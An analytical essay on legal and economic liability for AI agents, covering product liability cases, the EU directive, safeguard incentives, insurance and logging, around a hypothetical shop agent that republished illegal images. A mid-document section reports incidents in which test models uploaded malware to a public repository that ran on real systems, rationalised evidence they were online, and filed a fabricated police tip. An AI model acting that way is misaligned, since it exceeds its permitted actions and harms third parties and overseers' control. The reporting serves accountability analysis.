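Product liability is meant to help claimants because it concerns the condition of the product rather than the conduct of its maker. For design defects, though, it differs less from negligence than this suggests. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many American courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must describe the alternative and show that it was practical when the defendant sold the product.

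The same agent with a filter is an obvious alternative design, because its maker could have added the filter without changing what the agent does for honest customers. The approval step is more debatable, because a court also considers whether an alternative makes the product less useful or creates new dangers. For instance, an approval screen that displayed every file at full size might show the owner the abuse image.

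Some states instead test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either approach. Under its version of the risk test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This burden of proof matters in cases about agents because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how often its agents fetch illegal files and what a filter would cost.

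A warning that the agent "may download unlawful material" would not usually excuse a dangerous design if a safer one was practical. The warning would also reach only the owner, and the child could not act on it.

### AI software as a product in American courts

The first obstacle in the United States is that product liability developed around physical goods. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the *Restatement* excludes services, even commercial ones, although its notes record that many commentators wanted software to count as a product. An agent rented by the month looks rather like a service.

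The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who had begun using the app shortly after he turned 14, died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the app's makers had designed it to manipulate users like him by passing itself off as a real person. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

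On 21 May 2025, Judge Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss the design claim. She separated complaints about what the chatbots said from complaints about how the company built the app, and held that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

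Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) links this reasoning to the social media addiction litigation, in which the platforms also argued that they were services rather than products. According to the guide, the courts in both cases looked at functions and design and did not exempt software as a category. Other families sued after *Garcia*. UIC Law Library lists a case against OpenAI from August 2025 and three more against Character Technologies from September 2025. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the dispute by classifying AI systems as products.

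*Garcia* is a limited precedent because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope, but also considered the possibility that lawsuits would overwhelm the AI industry.

In the case of the archive, the distinction between design and expression favours the child. The child's claim over the missing filter concerns how the agent works and would be the same for any illegal image. The mechanic could also call the missing approval step a design defect, but the injury comes entirely from the words of an article, so a judge might well treat the claim as defamation. The developer could then raise Section 230 as well. The archive also differs from *Garcia* because Setzer used the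 product, while the child and the mechanic did not. American product liability does protect bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes, but mainly against physical injury.

*Garcia* is also relevant to a developer that supplies only the model. The judge let the claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had made a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing services suited to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that helped the subscription company build its agent is exposed to the same kind of claim. A developer that only sold access to a model that was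 not itself defective would argue that the missing filter was a defect in another company's product.

### The new European directive

EU legislation now treats software as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive (European Union, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) covers software however the supplier delivers it, including through the cloud or by subscription, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. An agent released in 2025 may still come under the new rules if a software update substantially modifies it, because the directive's preamble treats such an update as a new release.

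Information is not a product under the directive, so the abuse image and the article about the mechanic are not defective products, but the agent that published them may be. The agent is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the design, the instructions, foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, although evidence of one would help. The developer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in its documentation. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

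Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict it. The defence might protect a maker whose agent failed in a wholly new way, but it is very unlikely to protect one who left out a well-known filter.

The directive gives claimants considerable help with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant material, within limits that protect trade secrets. For the archive, this would include the agent's log and any internal tests of what it downloads. The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

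- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

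Several companies can be liable for the same damage, and the victim may claim the full amount from any of them. The subscription company is liable for the agent it sells under its own name, and the developer is liable for the model if the model is a defective component. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Only the victim's own fault can reduce what either company owes the victim, even if the shop owner was careless.

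### Which harms the directive covers

The directive offers these advantages only to individuals, not companies, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm that a doctor recognises and certifies. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own.

| Victim | Harm | Covered? |
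|---|---|---|
| Child in the CSAM image | Psychological illness from the republication | Yes, with medical evidence |
| Cyclist in the leaked nude photograph | Invasion of privacy | No, unless it leads to a recognised illness |
| Photographers | Lost licence fees | No |
| Mechanic | Lost reputation and customers | No |
| Visitor whose computer catches malware from the archive | Destroyed family photographs | Yes, if they cannot be recovered free of charge |
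| Visitor in the same position | Destroyed business records | No |

Most illegal content harms people's reputations, privacy or income, so the directive does little about it. It leaves other claims intact, so the cyclist can still seek compensation under the GDPR and the mechanic can still sue under national defamation law.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would also have applied to damage outside the Product Liability Directive's list. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal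 later that year. A claimant whose loss falls outside the Product Liability Directive now depends on the relevant country's ordinary rules of proof.

### When the developer was running the agent

Anthropic was the developer, deployer and owner in two incidents it disclosed in 2026, so nobody had to ask which of the three was responsible.

The first concerned malicious software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional targets. The company told the models that they had no internet access, but they were connected because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.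 One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then gained access to more of that company's systems.

Anthropic accepted that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also said the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. It had left them off to measure what the models could do, and it considered testing without them safe only if the tests were properly contained.

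In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September after a longer investigation, calling the behaviour misaligned and reckless. It also found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Its audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

The security company would have a fairly strong case on breach because Anthropic had told a model to attack computers, switched off the usual safeguards and relied on isolation that nobody had properly checked. The September account helps both sides on foreseeability. Anthropic could cite the audits that gave no warning, while a claimant could cite Anthropic's statement that earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of the same behaviour. American federal rules prevent a claimant from using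 later repairs to prove negligence, but they do not clearly cover a company's published explanation of what went wrong. The words about responsibility concern the fixes and are not an admission of legal liability.

A product claim would fit less well, because Anthropic was using the model in its own test and had not supplied it to anyone for that purpose. The EU directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but a business victim cannot claim under it.

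The second incident was a false report to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited several actions, including logging in and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions".

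Anthropic found its agent's fabricated homicide tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) acknowledges that the model should not have submitted the tip and describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

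The weak point in a claim against Anthropic is damage. A court might well find a breach, because an instruction not to submit forms to strangers would have been easy to add, but the tip named nobody and no investigator acted on it. If it had accused a real person and the police had arrested them, that person would have had a loss to claim for. The incident will make it harder for Anthropic to argue next time that a similar submission was unforeseeable.

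### How contracts move the loss

The developer, the subscription company and the shop owner can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A developer's standard terms typically exclude most promises about the product, cap the developer's liability and require the business customer to cover claims that arise from using it. The subscription company then puts similar terms in its contract with the shop.

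Developers sometimes promise to protect their customers from claims. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants if they used the built-in filters. An owner who relies on such a promise should check whether it covers existing photographs that an agent fetches, not just material that the model generates.

These contract terms don't bind the child, who never agreed to them. The child can collect from the defendant most able to pay, and the contracts then determine who finally bears the loss. Suppose a court awards the child $300,000 against the subscription company and the developer, and the child collects all of it from the company. The company may then ask the developer to contribute. If their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $20,000, the company has to bear the other $280,000 or recover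 it from the shop, which may have promised to pay but have no money.

The EU directive prohibits any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability towards the injured person. It does allow a small software firm to agree with the maker of a larger product that the maker will not seek repayment from the firm. In English law, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or personal injury. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable.

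### Public weights and modified agents

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, lets anyone run the model on their own computer. The developer can no longer see what those copies do, correct them or switch them off. A filter for known abuse images is normally part of the software around the model, not the weights. If the shop owner downloads a model and connects it to a separate browsing program, the missing filter looks more like a defect in that program than in the model. In *Garcia*, the judge thought Google would not be a component supplier merely because someone used technology it had made public.

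The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial, and supplying it in exchange for personal data usually does too, but putting it in a public repository does not by itself. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption could cover OpenClaw, the free program behind the MJ Rathbun agent, if its makers supply it non-commercially. It is less clear whether it covers a company that publishes model weights to attract customers to its paid services. Some licences for public weights also restrict how people may use them, which does not fit the directive's description of open-source software.

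Someone who substantially modifies an agent outside the manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into commercial service, becomes a manufacturer under the directive. The change must alter the agent's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a danger. Retraining a model to remove its refusals and selling the result as an agent for collecting files would probably meet this test, but giving an agent ordinary instructions would not. The modifier is not liable for a defect in a part that the change did not affect.

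In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. An owner who rewrites an agent's code to remove its filter is in much the same position as the company that cut the hole, but an owner who turns the filter off in the settings is not, because the developer supplied that setting and could foresee that people would use it.

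The same New York court qualified the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a meat grinder injured a teenage employee after a supermarket had removed the guard. A manufacturer that is not liable for the altered design may still be liable for failing to warn that using the machine without its guard is dangerous. A developer that knows its customers often remove the filter may therefore have to tell them what the agent could download without it.

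## How liability rules affect spending on safeguards

The developer of the bicycle shop's agent chose not to install a filter long before anyone could complain about the archive. The prospect of a court judgment might have changed that choice, though an actual judgment comes too late to do so. Economists study how much a company will spend on safeguards under each liability rule, and whether that amount is too little or too much for the potential harm.

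### The basic model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Let x be the amount a party spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm in money. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. The best level of care minimizes this sum, and beyond that point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

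A party that always pays for the harm it causes faces this sum, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. But many parties never pay, because the victim doesn't discover the harm, can't trace who caused it or can't prove the case. If q is the chance that a court holds the party liable, the party minimises x + q·p(x)·h. When q is low, the party behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is and spends too little on care.

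In a hypothetical case, a developer's agents perform a million tasks a year and cause 20 harms of $100,000 each, or $2 million in total. The developer could buy a filter that would prevent 80 per cent of these harms. Owners could instead review the agents' work, which would prevent 90 per cent but take time worth $2 a task.

| | Developer's filter | Owner review |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $400,000 | $2 million |
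| Harms prevented | 16 | 18 |
| Value of the harm prevented | $1.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Result | Gain of $1.2 million | Loss of $200,000 |

Only the filter is worth buying, although the review prevents more harm. Adding the review to the filter would be even worse value, because it would cost another $2 million and prevent at most $360,000 of the remaining harm. Reviewing only the tasks that publish something could be worthwhile. If those are one task in 20 and cause all the remaining harm, reviewing them would cost $100,000 and prevent $360,000 of harm.

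A developer that is certain to pay for every harm buys the filter, because spending $400,000 saves it $1.6 million in damages. If it expects to pay for only a share q of the harms, the filter saves it q × $1.6 million, which is less than $400,000 once q falls below 25 per cent. The developer then stops buying the filter, even though society loses a net $1.2 million a year without it.

The model also requires an estimate of the harm, h. If courts set damages too low, developers spend too little on safeguards even when they always pay those damages. This is a serious problem with CSAM, because no payment undoes the harm to the child.

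### Least-cost avoidance

In the example, the developer's filter prevents each harm for $25,000, while review by owners does so for about $111,000. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider, economists' term for the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and on this view it should be liable. If the owners were liable, they would not review anything, because a review costs an owner $2 and saves only $1.80 in expected damages.

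Liable owners might still get the filter by paying more for an agent that has it. The filter would save them $1.60 a task and cost the developer 40 cents. But as Shavell explains, a company can't charge more for a safer product if customers can't tell that it is safer. A shopkeeper comparing two subscriptions is unlikely to know which agent checks its downloads properly. And if the law makes neither party pay for harm to strangers, customers have little reason to care whether an agent has a filter.

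The idea of a single least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, which is seldom true of agents. The developer can compare files with lists of known images, but only the owner knows why the agent is visiting a notorious file dump. Kolt suggests allocating liability by two criteria: who could have prevented the harm, and who has the resources to remedy it. Access to safety tests and the power to change the agent's design would count under the first. Both criteria usually place liability on the developer or the subscription company before the shop owner.

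Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would let people who never chose to deal with an agent claim against both its developer and its user. The developer would be strictly liable. The user would be liable only for relying on the agent carelessly, because a user who checked every output by hand would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. The care expected of users would rise with what they knew about the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to inform them. Developers could abuse this by giving users too many warnings, so courts would have to ask whether a user could have acted on the information.

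Herbosch also sees a case for limiting what developers pay when an AI system benefits people who are not its customers. For instance, a drug-discovery tool may help future patients, but its developer may invest too little if it pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit. Herbosch would prefer insurance schemes or public subsidies to leaving the loss with victims. This argument applies only weakly to the bicycle archive, whose main purpose was to bring customers into one shop.

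### How strict liability and negligence affect the number of tasks

If courts set the standard of care correctly, strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to buy the filter. Under strict liability, the developer must also pay for the four harms the filter misses, but not under negligence, because buying the filter meets the standard of care.

The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects how much people use agents. Suppose filtering costs 40 cents per task and each task still causes 40 cents of harm. The developer has to recover 80 cents a task from customers under strict liability, but only 40 under negligence. Customers who value a task at 60 cents will therefore buy it under negligence, although it costs society 80. The result is too many tasks, even though each one is filtered as carefully as it should be.

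Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that courts can't easily check. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. For a developer, it might be how carefully engineers adjust the filter between releases.

Negligence gives victims a reason to protect themselves, but this is an advantage only if they can. The photographers could at least have attached licence terms that software can read, while the mechanic and the child in the CSAM image could have done nothing about the archive. As for legal costs, strict liability produces more claims, but each is simpler because nobody has to argue about the standard of care.

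### Owners who are too poor or too anonymous to pay

Strict liability does not help if the defendant never pays. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes a "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from a "judgment proof" one, who lacks the money for the damages. Both take too little care. The anonymous operator of the agent MJ Rathbun was a disappearing defendant. Anonymity lowers the chance that an owner is sued, and higher damages can make up for this, but they have no effect on an owner who is already unable to pay.

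Poor defendants also have little reason to insure. Shavell's earlier article *The judgment proof problem* (1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 that this person would not have to pay if uninsured.

The same problem affects small developers. Suppose the developer in the invented example has only $500,000. Under strict liability, it loses everything if it leaves out the filter. If it spends $400,000 on the filter, it loses its last $100,000 to the four remaining claims, so it gains nothing by buying it. Under negligence, the filter ends its liability and it keeps the $100,000. When companies are short of money, a negligence rule can therefore lead them to take more care than strict liability does.

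One remedy is to require people to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance before they engage in a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this can improve care but may also exclude people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile. A volunteer who runs an agent to fix bugs in scientific software could be one of them. Another remedy is to make a wealthier company liable as well. Commenters on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* pointed out that companies could then put each risky deployment into a separate shell company. When people run free software at home, there may be no wealthier company with any control over the agent.

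### The reward for not looking

Many rules on illegal content make liability depend on what a company knows. A company under such a rule can lower q by not finding out what its agents save. Suppose the developer in the example were liable only for files that its staff had identified as unlawful. Without a filter, it would pay nothing for the 20 harms. If it bought a filter, it would spend $400,000 and risk liability for every alert it handled badly.

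Kolt describes a similar danger in rules that depend on control, since operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents. Negligence rules create a milder version of this problem. One commenter on the forum post argued that a company that studies its model's dangers and then releases it anyway has created evidence of its own carelessness. A company may therefore prefer not to do the study.

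The doctrine of wilful blindness does not apply to a company that never investigates. Legislators could require companies to investigate, or protect those that do. The EU's Digital Services Act partly protects hosts that investigate voluntarily, but what a host learns can still count against it.

Companies do not always follow this incentive. American services are not required to search for CSAM, yet the CyberTipline received more than 20 million reports in 2024, nearly all of them from online services. Large companies care about their reputations and can cheaply compare uploads with a list. But a handful of companies sent most of those reports, so the figure is weak evidence of what a small agent business would do.

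### When strict liability discourages record-keeping

Under strict liability, a company is liable even for wrongs it didn't know about, but it may still prefer that nobody else discovers them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed this problem for companies whose employees break the law. Monitoring reduces a company's liability by deterring some wrongs, but also increases it by making the remaining wrongs easier for the authorities to discover. For example, a securities firm that records its brokers' calls will prevent some fraud and create evidence of the rest.

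In their numerical example, five employees commit a wrong if the company does not monitor, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each wrong. If the company monitors, three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. With a fine of F for each detected wrong, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but leaves the company worse off, and a larger fine widens the gap.

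Arlen and Kraakman propose keeping strict liability but varying the penalty. A company that monitors, investigates and reports pays a reduced fine, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. Any other company pays a much higher default fine. The table applies this to their example, using invented figures of $100,000 for each harm and $50,000 for monitoring.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring and reporting |
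|---|---|---|
| Wrongs committed | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of detection | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Company's expected cost if every fine is $200,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Company's expected cost if the default fine is $400,000 and the reduced fine $200,000 | $400,000 | $350,000 |

The two-level fine makes monitoring the cheaper choice and reporting worthwhile. In the original example, once a company has found a wrong, the authorities have an 80 per cent chance of finding it too, so staying silent costs an expected $320,000, compared with $200,000 for reporting it. The reduced fine stays above zero because companies would otherwise ignore the remaining harm when deciding how much business to do.

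Arlen and Kraakman also considered barring the authorities from using a company's own records against it, as some American states had done for environmental audits. They objected that this protects the employee who committed the wrong as well as the company. The rule would be worse if applied to autonomous agents' logs, because a log may be the only evidence a victim has.

The analysis needs adjusting for software because employees behave better when they think someone is watching, while an agent's log reduces harm only if somebody uses it to stop the agent or correct a fault. A company that keeps logs but doesn't read them takes on the extra liability without reducing harm. But logs can also help an honest company prove that an owner gave the unlawful instruction, so not every company will want to delete them.

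The proposal also suits public penalties better than compensation, because it would be unfair to pay the child in the CSAM image less when the subscription company kept good logs. A regulator could reduce the company's fine while the child still received full compensation, and Arlen and Kraakman allow for combining civil liability with a criminal default penalty in this way. Courts would need to judge whether a company's monitoring was adequate, but they could do so by deciding whether some further measure would have been worth its cost, without working out the ideal system.

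Since federal sentencing guidelines for organisations took effect in 1991, American law has moved from strict vicarious liability towards judging companies by their efforts to prevent wrongdoing, according to *Organizational Misconduct*. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines' penalty reductions did not give companies enough reason to monitor for wrongdoing and report it.

### Over-blocking

A developer pays when its agent publishes something unlawful, but usually not when the agent refuses to publish something lawful. Suppose a stricter filter setting would prevent one more harm of $100,000 but block 30,000 lawful tasks, each worth $5 to its owner and $1 in profit to the developer. Society would lose $150,000 to save $100,000, but the developer would still choose the stricter setting because it would lose only $30,000 in profit to avoid paying $100,000.

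Under negligence, uncertainty about the standard of care can also lead a company to do more than the law requires. Shavell explains that a company may do this to be safe, because a court might misjudge how careful it was.

Copyright notices provide the most direct evidence of over-removal. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained to each in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights. Seven removed the text. In a similar test, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider. The British provider removed it, while the American one first asked for the sworn statement that US law requires. These tests are small and old, but they isolate the provider's decision because the researchers knew the complaints were false.

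A much larger study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), examined the complaints themselves. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google Search. In about 4 per cent, the material complained of did not match the copyrighted work. About 28 per cent had features that raised clear questions about their validity. These figures do not measure wrongful removals, and a doubtful request may still concern a real infringement. But they show how many mistaken requests can reach a service that has a legal reason to comply quickly.

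Liability can lead a company to close a whole service. FOSTA, an American law signed in April 2018, made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, and removed Section 230's protection from some claims over sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its American personal ads in March, before the president signed the bill, explaining that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of those ads had nothing to do with trafficking. A federal appeals court did not confirm a narrow reading of the new crime until 2023.

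The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence under FOSTA only once. It also found that advertising had moved to sites abroad, which made evidence harder to collect. For *Erased* (2020), Blunt and Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72 per cent reported greater economic instability after the law, and about 34 per cent reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample. The FBI had also seized Backpage, the main advertising site, five days before FOSTA became law, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two events.

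Agent companies have a stronger commercial reason than these services not to refuse work, because people pay for agents that finish their tasks. A host loses almost nothing when it deletes one customer's file, and Craigslist's personal advertisements were free. However, an agent company's mistakes would be harder to notice. A person whose page disappears can notice and object, whereas an owner may never learn that the agent left 50 lawful photographs out of an archive.

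The type of content matters even more. No version of a known abuse image is lawful to publish, and matching files against a list of known images produces few errors. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, reports that border officers can check a device against the national database of known images in about 15 seconds. The system alerts the officer without displaying the image. There is no comparable list of false accusations or unlicensed photographs. A developer strictly liable for defamation would probably stop its agent from publishing any criticism of named people, even when it is true.

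### Testing for material that is illegal to possess

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. With CSAM, a successful attempt may itself be a crime. A tester who gets an image model to produce an abuse image has created and possesses that image. A tester who sends an agent to a site known for such images, to see what it brings back, can hardly claim they were unexpected. The law therefore deters careful developers from running the tests that would reveal the danger.

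American federal law contains no general exception for safety testing. The defence for prompt destruction or reporting suits an accidental discovery better than a planned programme of tests. But the law does permit some useful work:

- The national clearinghouse that runs the CyberTipline may give online services the digital fingerprints of known images, so that they can search for copies without having the originals.
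- A service that reports an image has limited protection from liability for doing so, and may keep the report's contents for longer than the required year in order to combat child exploitation.

Researchers can also check files without viewing them. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image models. He compared fingerprints and sent suspected links to organisations that could lawfully verify them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them.

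The developer of a browsing agent could adapt this method by building a closed website of harmless pictures and adding their fingerprints to a test copy of the blocklist. If the agent saves one of the pictures, the filter has a gap. The test can show whether the filter covers compressed folders and thumbnails, for example, but not whether the agent would recognise a new abuse image that isn't on any list. An image developer can test separately whether a model produces adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, but has to infer from the results whether it would combine them.

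Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to possess CSAM generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do, under what the government calls the Technology Testing Defence. The Act does not authorise developers to test until the minister uses this power. The government's factsheet describes the defence as concerning image generators, so it offers little to a company whose agent might download an existing image. English law treats that download as making an image, and an older exception applies only if making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, so a routine product test might not qualify.

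### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance can pay victims whom a defendant could not, but it may also make the defendant less careful. According to Shavell, whether it does depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. In the invented example, an insurer that can verify the filter would charge about $400,000 to cover the four remaining harms, compared with $2 million for a developer without a filter. The saving on the premium easily pays for the filter. If the insurer can't tell which developers have the filter, it charges them all the same, and each saves money by leaving the filter out.

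Insurers have become more reluctant to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose to add them to general liability policies, the ordinary cover that a shop buys. One version applies only to the cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertising. The mechanic's claim, and perhaps some of the photographers' claims, might have come under that part.

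The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Insurers fear, among other things, that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which would prevent them from spreading losses across unrelated customers as they usually do.

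In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist policies, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for some losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before it offers cover, which is the kind of observation Shavell's argument requires. But owners who have never thought about this risk are unlikely to buy a specialist policy, and may not notice a new exclusion in their existing one. Compulsory insurance would also fail if no insurer would sell it at a price small businesses could afford.

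### Logs and agent identifiers

Every rule discussed so far depends on whether someone can show which agent acted, for whom and on what instruction. Without that evidence, q is close to zero, and the choice between strict liability and negligence hardly matters. If there is no record of what the agents did, a regulator can't reward good monitoring and an insurer can't price it.

Kolt discusses a proposal for identifiers that indicate an agent was involved in an activity, real-time surveillance of agents, and logs of their actions. Software is well suited to this because it can automatically produce a detailed record, which a human assistant would not. The list of pages visited and files uploaded is strong evidence, but the model's written reasoning is weaker because, as Kolt notes, it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

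For the bicycle archive, a useful log would hold the owner's instruction, the source and fingerprint of each file, any warnings, the approval settings and the time of publication. It should not hold another copy of the CSAM image. The subscription company already keeps a list of pages and downloads, but the liability rules don't specify how long it should keep the list or whether it should let victims see it. The EU's AI Act requires detailed logging only for high-risk systems, and an agent that compiles pictures for a shop is unlikely to be one. It is also unclear whether the EU product liability directive's presumption against defendants who withhold evidence applies to a company that never made the record.

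Identifiers would help most where logs cannot be obtained, as in the MJ Rathbun case. An identifier that a court could trace to an account holder would have raised q without making the operator's name public. It would also create a commercial problem for developers, because websites could use it to recognise and block their agents, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's assistant.

A complete record also creates risks, because it shows what an owner read, bought and wrote, and criminals or an employer could misuse it. Some people have good reasons to publish anonymously. Requiring a court order before disclosure and setting a fixed date for deletion would reduce these risks. Neither measure would affect a person who runs free software at home and removes the identifier from the code.

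## Proposed rules for agents and what they would change

In October 2026, members of Congress announced two proposals to hold companies liable for what their agents do. Other proposals date from 2025. Most of them address hacking or chatbots that harm their own users, so they would do little about the bicycle archive. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Two of the main sponsors, Dick Durbin and Cynthia Lummis, leave the Senate at the same time.

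The economics of safeguards suggests three tests for these proposals. A good rule puts liability on the party that can prevent the harm cheaply, makes a company better off if it finds out what its agents do, and ensures that someone can afford to compensate the victim.

### The White House position

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue for this, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

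There is a good case for this approach. Judges can apply the duty to take reasonable care to technology that no legislator foresaw, whereas a statute written for the chatbots of 2023 might not have covered agents. Small developers would not have to register or pay for audits. Even Paul Ohm, who wants new legislation, told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

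Experts reply that current law may not cover an agent that acts alone. Hacking law requires intent, and perhaps no person intended the attack. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame when both the developer and the user shaped what the agent did. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers must stop their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

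Bessent's principle is also stricter than the law he wants to rely on. Under current American law, the companies behind the archive are not automatically liable for what they built. The child's negligence claim could fail because the harm is psychological, *Cox* protects the companies from most claims over the owner's copying, and Section 230 may protect them from the mechanic's claim. To make creators liable for whatever they build, Congress would have to change all three rules.

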